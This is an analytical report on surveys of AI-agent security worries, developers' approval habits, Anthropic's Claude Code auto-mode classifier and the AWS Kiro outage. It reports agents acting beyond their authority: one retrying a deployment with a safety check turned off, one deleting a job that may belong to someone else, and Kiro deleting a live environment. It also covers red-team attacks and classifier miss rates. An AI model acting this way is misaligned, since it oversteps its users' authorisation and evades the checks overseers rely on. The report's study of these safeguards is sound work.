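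A Darktrace article, republished by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, interpreted the top three differently, describing them all as ways that somebody might manipulate AI systems to bypass traditional controls. But data also leaks without manipulation, as when an employee pastes a customer list into a chatbot. The two interpretations call for different safeguards. Darktrace's article recommends monitoring prompts in real time, and the company has launched a product for overseeing AI tools. An employer who is mainly worried about employees pasting in data might start with a list of approved tools.

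The controls respondents reported fit their worries fairly well. To protect against generative AI risks, 60% had restricted access to AI tools by identity or role, and 54% used data loss prevention software, which blocks sensitive material from leaving the company. Only 34% filtered prompts or outputs, and 4% had no controls. The worries may have led to the controls, or security leaders may have described the risks that their existing tools address, since companies were using access restrictions and data loss prevention long before language models.

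Just 37% had a formal policy for the safe use of AI, down from 45% in 2025, while 52% were still discussing one. Some of the fall could come from a different mix of respondents. Markovic (2026) reported a higher figure in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*. The technology publisher O'Reilly polled 209 security professionals in September 2026 and found that nearly three in four organisations had rules for AI use. "Rules" is a looser term than "formal policy", so both figures could be right.

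O'Reilly's results also suggest that a policy's content matters more than its existence. At companies with a comprehensive policy, 17% of respondents said staff use of unapproved AI tools was widespread, compared with 35% at companies with a basic policy and about the same share at companies with none. Companies that write comprehensive policies may also enforce them better, or may have been more careful to begin with.

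### Comparisons with ransomware, phishing and stolen passwords

A good direct comparison would ask security staff to rate their own organisation's agents, ransomware, phishing, stolen credentials and cloud misconfiguration on one scale. Several surveys come close, but none of their published results provides this:

- PwC asked security leaders which threats they were least prepared for. According to Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, the figures show how many put each threat in their top five.
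- Bitdefender, a security vendor, surveyed more than 1,200 IT and security professionals in six countries, and SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* (2026) summarised the results.
- HYPR, which sells identity software, commissioned a survey about identity security that Security Today's *AI Displaces Stolen Credentials as Top Identity Concern* (2026) covered.
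- ISACA (2025), a professional association, asked 2,963 people in security, audit and related fields what would keep them awake at night in 2026.

| Survey | What people judged | AI threats | Older threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Least prepared for | Attacks on AI systems, 50% | Cloud threats, 40%; third-party breaches, 34%; ransomware, 33% |
| Bitdefender, in SC Media | Main concerns within their own environment | Internal AI systems and language models, 45% | Cloud infrastructure and applications, 44% |
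| HYPR, in Security Today | Main identity concerns | Generative AI, 53%; agentic AI, 45% | Stolen credentials, in a lower position |
| ISACA | Most likely to keep them awake | AI-driven threats and deepfakes, 59% | Failure to detect or respond to a breach, 36%; insiders and human error, 35% |

AI comes first in every row, but the rows cover different threats. ISACA asked about attackers who use AI. Security Today presents HYPR's result as a shift to automated attacks on an industrial scale, which suggests that its respondents also had criminals' agents in mind. PwC and Bitdefender asked about a company's own AI systems, which include chatbots and prediction models as well as agents. A company can respond to an attacker's agent with better login checks, but restricting its own agents' permissions won't restrain the attacker's.

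Some of the categories also overlap. A criminal can use generative AI to write a phishing email and steal a password, so someone who chose generative AI in HYPR's survey may have been worried about stolen credentials.

PwC's question is the closest to the ideal comparison, but it measured preparedness rather than fear. A company that has rehearsed for ransomware for years might leave it out of its top five and still consider it the most damaging threat. PwC's results are also hard to compare across years. In the *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, cloud threats were the top preparedness gap at 33%, but PwC counted only each leader's top three that year. The rise to 40% could simply reflect the two extra choices.

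In O'Reilly's survey, 55% of respondents had encountered AI-generated phishing in the past year, more than any other attack, yet only about a quarter listed it as a top concern. Mike Loukides of O'Reilly suspects that people are used to phishing and trust their filters to catch much of it. If so, the low rating partly reflects confidence in a safeguard. The IBM developers similarly ranked risks with a known remedy lower.

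This explanation doesn't work for prompt injection, which has no reliable remedy but worried only 11% of O'Reilly's respondents. Loukides thought that was too low and cited research that found hidden text meant to fool AI in about one résumé in 100. Developers may encounter such attacks more often. Snyk's *The Secure Path to AI-Powered Development* reports that a prompt injection attack had already targeted 33% of developers. But that figure measures exposure, not how developers would rank prompt injection against a stolen password.

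In Bitdefender's survey, 41.8% of respondents had experienced a breach of cloud infrastructure or applications in the previous 12 months, 35.9% had experienced fraud through company email, and 25.6% had experienced ransomware. Respondents were about as concerned about AI as about the cloud, but SC Media gives no matching figure for internal AI systems, so only the concern about the cloud can be compared with actual breaches.

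When O'Reilly asked specifically about agents, respondents worried most that agents had excessive permissions or no obvious owner, followed by poor monitoring. Security teams have the same worries about forgotten employee accounts, but agents make the problem harder because login systems assume that an identity stays stable, while an agent may hand part of its work to another agent. The concern about ownership fits PwC's results. When PwC asked chief executives and security and risk leaders who was accountable for AI, 29% named the technology function, 26% a dedicated AI leader or team, and 17% the CISO or security function.

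### How a reader poll became a survey of 500 security chiefs

The widely repeated statistic that 48% of security professionals consider agents the top attack vector (route of attack) for 2026 comes from a poll of readers of the cybersecurity news site Dark Reading. The site asked readers about the four predictions for 2026 that experts had most often sent its reporters, according to its own account, reproduced in OODA Loop's brief on the poll (2026).

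*2026: The Year Agentic AI Becomes the Attack-Surface Poster Child* (SecureAuth, 2026) gives the full results under the heading "Most Likely to Happen in 2026". Attacks involving agentic AI received 48% of votes, deepfake threats 29%, boards making security a priority 13%, and passwordless login 10%. Only two of the four options were threats, and agentic AI received 62% of the votes for those two. Readers who expected ransomware to be the year's biggest problem could not vote for it.

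Other companies and writers overstated the poll result when they repeated it. Kiteworks' *Agentic AI* lists the four options correctly but reports that nearly half of professionals consider agents "the single most dangerous attack vector". Readers had voted on what was likely, and a likely attack may do little damage. *The Agent Governance Stack* puts agents ahead of ransomware and supply chain compromise, neither of which was an option in the poll.

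CallSphere, which sells AI voice agents, describes the source as a survey of 500 CISOs and security leaders across North America and Europe. It also attributes to Dark Reading the finding that 83% of companies plan to deploy agents but only 29% are ready to secure them. *83% of Companies Plan to Deploy AI Agents. 29% Can Secure Them* (2026) traces both figures to a separate Cisco report.

A real survey of 500 CISOs would have been better evidence, because a researcher could have selected them to represent a wider group. Readers of a news site choose whether to vote, and those who vote in a poll about next year's threats may be the ones most interested in agents. More votes would not correct such a bias. SecureAuth and Kiteworks do not say how many people voted.

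Many of the companies that publish or repeat these figures sell products meant to address the risks they describe. SecureAuth sells access control and argues that it matters more than safety features in the model. Okta, another identity company, reports in *Global CISO Insights 2026* that roughly 80% of CISOs who were fully confident they knew where their agents were remained highly concerned about excessive access. These companies may still be right, since O'Reilly doesn't sell identity software and its respondents also ranked excessive permissions first. A sponsor's interests probably affect the choice of survey questions more than the answers.

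Darktrace's published list of eight worries does not include overeager agents, and neither do the PwC and Dark Reading surveys, which asked about attacks. Respondents who feared overeager agents may have selected excessive permissions as their concern in surveys that offered that option.

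## Developers who know the risks and approve actions anyway

Security staff worry about agents with excessive permissions, but developers who use coding agents grant many of those permissions themselves, often one approval prompt at a time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that those who had heard of agents leaking secrets looked less closely before approving an action than those who had not.

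The researchers recruited participants in August and September 2026 through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Of the 583 submissions, basic checks removed 122, including duplicates, failed attention checks and five that identified themselves as bots or language models. The researchers removed another 251 that took less than 13 minutes, compared with a median of 24 minutes in the pilot. They then read 38 suspicious responses and rejected seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

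All 251 submissions excluded by the time limit came from the social media and referral group. Many were probably from bots or people who only wanted the $6 reward, but some may have been from honest developers who rush through surveys and might also rush through approval prompts. The main results pointed in the same direction among the Prolific respondents. Half of the final sample used agents daily, and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States.

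### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers reviewing code read a finished change, often as a diff of the lines added and removed, but when they approve an action, they have to predict what a command will do before it runs. The command's effects may never appear in the code. For example, an agent could read a password file while fixing a bug and still produce a flawless fix.

Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review.

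Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The more specific habit of inspecting diffs did seem to carry over to approvals. Developers who did this were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

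The 61% includes anyone who quickly approved at least one type of action, even a developer who reads every delete command but lets the agent search the web freely. Wu and colleagues accept that quick approval can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions, so the figure doesn't measure how many developers were careless.

### Awareness and concern

Of the 201 developers who answered a question about incidents, 147 knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code with passwords written into it. Forty-six reported none, and eight gave no clear answer.

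| | Often approved an action type without close review | Did not | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of an incident or worrying practice | 103 (70%) | 44 | 103 ÷ 44 = 2.34 |
| Not aware | 20 (43%) | 26 | 20 ÷ 26 = 0.77 |

The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, which here gives about 3.04. Wu and colleagues report 3.02, probably because their statistical method estimates it slightly differently. Aware developers were about 1.6 times as likely to approve without looking closely (70% versus 43%), even though the odds ratio is about 3.

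The estimate is also imprecise because the unaware group is small. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.46 to 6.38, so the true association could be modest or very strong. In the social media group alone, some estimates were so uncertain that there may be no association. Even so, the result contrasts with Wash and Rader's 2015 survey of home users, in which people with only weak beliefs about threats were the least likely to protect themselves.

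Wu and colleagues also found no statistically significant link between developers' concerns and their use of safeguards in any of 80 comparisons. Between 62% and 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about each of leaked secrets, leaked personal data, excessive permissions, insecure code and unsafe commands. Because most respondents were highly concerned, the survey had limited power to detect the effect of concern. More worried developers were somewhat more likely to take certain privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from their prompts.

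### Which safeguards developers used

Sixty-three percent of developers required approval or a warning before risky actions, making this behavioural safeguard the most common. Many of them said they often approved actions without close review. Fifty-three percent restricted what the agent could access, an infrastructure safeguard, and half required extra human review for high-risk changes.

Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Developers may have seen little benefit in logs because they are an intangible defence, but a lack of suitable tools could also explain this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of practitioners wanted a lasting record or audit log of an agent's activity. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, developers asked for agents whose actions they could limit, observe or undo in 59% of the 175 usable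 answers.

Developers usually intervened to correct the agent's work. Sixty-five percent had done so because the agent misunderstood the task, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Risky commands may be rarer than misunderstandings. The survey recorded why developers stepped in, but not how many risky commands they saw and let through. Developers cared about this kind of harm, since 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. They may have relied on the agent to tell them when to pay attention.

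### Does heavier use explain the pattern?

People who use agents a lot hear more about what goes wrong and have more prompts to approve. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's usage data show that experienced Claude Code users give the agent more autonomy than new users do. Heavy use could therefore lead to both awareness of the risks and quick approvals, without either causing the other.

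Wu and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how often and for how long each developer had used agents, and for how the developer was recruited. If these differences explained the whole association, the odds ratio should have fallen to about 1, but it fell only from 3.02 to 2.76. The adjustment is rough, though, because a developer who runs several agents on a production system all day and one who asks a single agent for help with a script each morning both count as daily users.

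The causation could also be reversed, since developers who approve actions freely may see more things go wrong and therefore become aware of incidents. Each respondent took the survey only once, so it can't show whether the awareness or the habit came first.

In a smaller study, *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers about security and then, in the same session, watched 14 of them complete a coding task with an AI assistant. Even engineers who had just described the relevant vulnerabilities left security out of their first prompts. Bappy and colleagues give the total who left it out as 14 in one place and 12 in another. Only two engineers caught security problems that the task description hadn't mentioned, one of them by asking the assistant whether any other concerns remained.

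Heavier use can't easily explain why one person says one thing and does another within an hour. However, the stakes were low, and one engineer who was satisfied with his result said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it in his actual job. The study also concerned writing secure code rather than approving actions, so it is better evidence for a general gap between knowledge and behaviour than for Wu and colleagues' specific result.

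### Do approval prompts lose their force?

Repetition probably makes approval prompts less effective. Of the 107 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues asked about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. One complained about having to click something every ten seconds, which "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and ship the work if it passed a test.

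Some approval prompts give developers too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt might show a routine command that runs a script without revealing what the script does, so even a developer who knows the risks could approve it.

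People approve unwanted actions even when they have seen only a few prompts, so fatigue from months of prompts can't be the whole explanation. In Yan's experiment, participants who judged all 18 actions in the simulated day approved 40% of the requests that went beyond their instructions. Participants who had first written their own rules saw about 11 prompts on average, yet approved 67% of such requests they saw. These figures aren't directly comparable, because people with their own rules saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. Participants probably approved some of the extra actions because they seemed helpful. Among those who judged every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

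### Is code the product, and are actions only a means?

Developers have to answer for the code they deliver, but others may not care which commands produced it unless something breaks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents. The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, though they also described setting limits and planning with the agent beforehand. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. The developers rarely watched agents run and at most glanced at logs of the agents' actions.

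This fits the low rate of logging in Wu and colleagues' survey. It may also explain why developers who inspected diffs were more careful about some actions, since a diff gives them something concrete to examine. But the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was often little to watch. Twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

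Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. The difference between how developers review code and how they review actions may therefore be one of degree.

Developers might also approve quickly because something else protects them. Some of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, which is often sensible. If this were common, developers who gave agents more autonomy should also have used more safeguards. Wu and colleagues found no such link in 110 comparisons, although they didn't ask about allowlists, which let developers approve specific actions in advance. For six of the seven action types, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical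 systems reported more approvals without close review than the other developers did. Their employers may have had protections that the survey missed, but the difference is hard to explain as a sensible response to low risk.

### Looking closely and still missing the problem

Closer review helps only if people can recognise a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the automatic checks. The programmers missed 43 of 71 faults, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, though skill in the programming language did.

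A visible failure seemed to make the programmers more alert, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the fault. These numbers are small and concern code rather than approvals, but they suggest that knowing about a past incident may do little to keep a developer alert if the agent has worked properly since.

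In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when someone has manipulated an agent into misleading them. Each of 303 participants completed three realistic tasks, in areas such as hiring, travel, email and software development, without knowing that the researchers had tampered with the agents. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

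Participants saw one of three kinds of warning. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem and 2.7% correctly identified the cause. The noticing rate rose to 20% with a reminder beside every response and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the task. Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is probably a share of tasks. Each person completed three tasks, which would explain why the noticing rate across all three warnings was 14.1% even though 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed at least one problem.

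Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants with every warning, at 6.8% against 9.6% with the weakest one. Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but trust how it works. That is plausible, but they report no significance test for the gap. If the rates count tasks, the group sizes in the results imply that experts noticed something in about 14 of 207 tasks and the others in about 33 of 342, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise gave people no visible protection.

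Participants gave the medical task the highest severity rating, 4.33 out of 5, but noticed the manipulation only 7.3% of the time. Li and colleagues see this as a gap between awareness and action. Participants rated severity after finishing the tasks, though, so the rating doesn't show what they were thinking while they worked. Most also never realised anything was wrong. The developers Wu and colleagues studied, by contrast, knew agents could cause harm and often approved actions without looking closely.

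The interrupting alert worked best when people could easily check the agent's answer. It raised the share of participants who noticed the manipulation from about 10% to 50% on a web search task, but only from 8% to 15% on a travel task. Participants who saw the stronger warnings and still missed the manipulation often trusted agents more afterwards. One IT professional in this group said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

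## Claude Code's approval prompts and the classifier that replaced them

Anthropic had to deal with careless approvals in its own product, Claude Code. The tool originally asked for the developer's approval before running any shell command (an instruction typed to the computer) or changing any file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this default "purposefully conservative". The design relied on the developer to stop and judge each action.

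Developers who found the approval prompts tiresome could either run the agent in a sandbox, which needed new configuration for each new capability, or turn the checks off with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure had reached 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and Anthropic took this as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex.

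But good judgment would also produce a high approval rate, because most of an agent's commands are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve 99.9%, more than Claude Code's users did. Those users refused about 30 prompts in every 1,000. The dangerous one may always have been among the 30, and developers may have refused the rest because they disliked the agent's approach. Or the refusals may have been unrelated to danger, in which case users approved nearly every dangerous command.

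Anthropic contrasts the 3% of single actions that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject when Claude Code proposes one before starting work. Users do push back on some requests, but rejecting a plan often just means asking for a better one. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, users of the current version turn down a plan by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change. A plan also describes the work in terms a developer already uses, while an approval prompt may show a single obscure command. The difference in rates fits other evidence that developers watch the product more closely than the steps towards it, but it doesn't show that they approve anything dangerous.

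Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts were failing, because many users chose not to be asked. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost any command. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of these users were working in a sandbox.

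### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic also tested directly whether people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. Anthropic then checked whether the classifier would have blocked the same commands.

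| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the figures 143, 937, 800 and 6, and the others follow by subtraction. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone, so routine human approval added almost nothing in this test. A person who saw only a few doubtful actions might do better than one who had to approve everything.

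Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition seems to have made them less careful, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the testers who clicked fastest also saw the most prompts, differences between testers would explain part of the drop. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because even early in a session about five in six testers approved the command.

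Developers would probably do better in their own work. The testers had no project to lose, and a stranger is less likely than the owner to notice the name of a production database. The testers may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in the paid study could do real damage. Their experience is also unclear, because Anthropic's text describes them as professional testers, while a chart caption quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) describes them as developers.

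Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it had commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. It reports that users of auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The classifier also probably does well on clearly dangerous commands because it has written rules against them. Still, to match it, developers would have to catch more than six times as many commands as the testers did. The exact figures may not carry over to real projects, but a gap that large probably wouldn't disappear.

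### What the classifier checks

The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take. Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations from it so that the agent couldn't talk it into a bad decision. Routine actions such as searching through files go ahead without review. For the actions it reviews, the classifier checks what a command would actually do, whether a rule forbids that, and whether the user authorised it.

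The rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security settings and skipping review on shared systems. By default, the classifier trusts only the project the agent is working on. Companies can add their own trusted systems in ordinary prose, and Anthropic advises them to describe these systems as they would to a new engineer.

It is harder to judge whether a user authorised an action than whether the action is dangerous. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but a request to "force-push this branch" does. A developer answering an approval prompt has to make the same judgment, but knows what they meant by the request.

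When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the approval prompts return. A separate filter scans for planted instructions in what the agent reads and adds a warning if it finds any.

Anthropic's March version checked actions in two stages. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real overeager ones. A slower second check reviewed only the actions the first had flagged. It cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Accepting more misses in return for fewer interruptions was reasonable, because the product's users were already switching off checks that interrupted them too often.

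Most of a classifier's blocks can be false alarms even when its false alarm rate is low. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, then every 1,000 actions produce about four false alarms and 0.9 correct blocks. Fewer than one block in five would be correct. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is working. The number of blocks isn't enough to show that, because it includes false alarms. One Gusto engineer did say that the blocks he saw made sense.

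### Rules drawn from known incidents

Anthropic tuned the classifier to two of the four causes of dangerous actions it lists, overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because it had specific examples of them from internal testing. Known incidents directly shaped this safeguard. Anthropic had a log of its own incidents, whereas the security chiefs who won budgets after a breach made the news relied on other companies' failures.

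Some of the actions that auto mode's classifier is meant to block come from that log. In one incident, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. In another, a safety check stopped a deployment and the agent tried again with the check turned off.

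A safeguard built from known incidents is limited by which incidents people noticed and recorded. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, which it had found because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test left out any that nobody noticed. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate for actions like these could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

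Like an infrastructure limit, the classifier can still help with causes it wasn't tuned for. Anthropic later brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for failures missing from Anthropic's own log. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the system it was protecting. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

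*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The paper describes this workload as fundamentally different from the one behind Anthropic's figure.

| Published | What auto mode had to stop | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| March | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
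| April | Dangerous actions on the ambiguous tasks of Ji and colleagues | 81% |
| August | 1,053 commands shown to paid testers | 11% |
| August | Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 7% |

The figures don't form a trend, because the tasks differ and Anthropic kept changing the classifier. But they show that a single miss rate is a poor predictor of how auto mode will perform on a particular team's work. A team that gives its agent vague instructions for work on shared systems should probably expect a higher miss rate than the August figures.

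The most impressive result concerns prompt injection, but most of it comes from the models' own resistance rather than the classifier. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against the same models was still only 0.09%, which left the classifier little room to improve on it.

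Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study would still have run. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which is an infrastructure safeguard.

### Harm in flagged sessions

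Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A language model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

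This evidence is valuable because actual damage matters more than planted commands, but the comparison covers only flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode, and those rates could change the result. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and all the serious unrequested harm was in flagged sessions, that harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. If they flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would keep its full advantage.

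The two groups may also have been doing different work, since developers chose their own mode. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, does the same when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. If many developers do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and will look worse even if manual review works well.

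Anthropic recommends this kind of caution. In March, it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. In August, it said that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The statements are compatible because the first is about careful reviewers and the second is about typical ones. Anthropic based its default on how people actually answered prompts.

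### The change of default

Anthropic made auto mode available to all users on 10 July. From 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. The change came later for Enterprise customers and people who used the models through other cloud providers, to give administrators time to review it. According to Anthropic's changelog, auto mode became the default in interactive terminal sessions and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider on 28 September. The third-party *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed on 12 November that it was still the default.

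Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and in runs that another program starts with nobody at the keyboard. In those unattended runs, the agent can't take actions that need approval unless someone has arranged it in advance. Administrators can also turn auto mode off. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team users.

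The change altered how developers were protected without requiring them to learn anything. They had approval prompts one week and a classifier the next, with a brief notice explaining the difference. Jeroen Vonk, who had chosen auto mode for himself in June, notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. Anthropic also stopped charging for the classifier's extra computation, for subscribers in August and for Enterprise and API customers in September.

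Nobody surveyed users' beliefs before and after the switch, so it is an assumption that those beliefs stayed the same. The assumption is reasonable for the first days, because a software update is unlikely to change how thousands of developers think about agents overnight. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions predates the new default, and people who chose auto mode early may have used it differently from people who received it automatically.

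The effect also depends on what each developer did before. Those who approved prompts without reading them probably gained the most protection. Those who had written very broad rules for shell commands gained too, because auto mode suspends such rules while it runs. Careful reviewers may have lost some protection if they accepted the new default, though they can return to manual approval with a keystroke.

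The default did least for developers who had chosen to bypass the checks, although Anthropic had designed auto mode with them in mind. If they had saved that choice in their settings, their sessions still started without checks, and Claude Code asked them at most once whether they wanted to switch. They still had to decide that the protection was worth having. Kunsman did so because he wanted the speed of working without checks but worried about prompt injection. He found auto mode far faster than answering prompts.

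## Two production failures at Amazon and Replit, and how each was explained

Anthropic could study its agents' mistakes in a private log before redesigning Claude Code, but Amazon and Replit had to explain theirs in public. Amazon's incident involved its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Replit is a service for building software by describing it to an AI agent. In each case, a coding agent damaged a live system and the company responded mainly with infrastructure safeguards. Amazon blamed an engineer's access rights, while Replit's chief executive accepted that the company's agent had done something that should have been impossible.

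### The AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use. Four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" on which the service ran, causing a 13-hour interruption. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. One senior employee mentioned at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

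Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only one service in one of 39 regions: AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. It also said no customer had asked about the interruption. An engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action, and called AI's involvement a coincidence.

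The two accounts agree that someone was using an AI tool with too much access. They differ, or leave gaps, on several other points:

| Point | Employees' account | Amazon's account | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | No confirmation or denial | Which commands ran, and whether anyone approved them |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as their operators | One engineer's role was too broad | Whether AWS meant agents to have all of an engineer's permissions |
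| Second approval | The engineers did not need it | Peer review became mandatory afterwards | Why this work was exempt |
| Scale | 13 hours | "Brief" and "extremely limited" | How long the service was down, by Amazon's own count |
| Second outage | It involved Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding tool | It happened outside AWS | What failed, and how badly |

Amazon made peer review mandatory after the outage, which gives the employees' account some support because it suggests that engineers could previously access at least some production systems without review. Amazon said in a published statement that the claim that the second outage had affected AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is partly about which division it belonged to.

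Amazon also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. If so, either someone approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro to act without asking. Amazon's explanation does not settle which, and the two would call for different remedies. A role that was too broad explains only why the deletion was possible.

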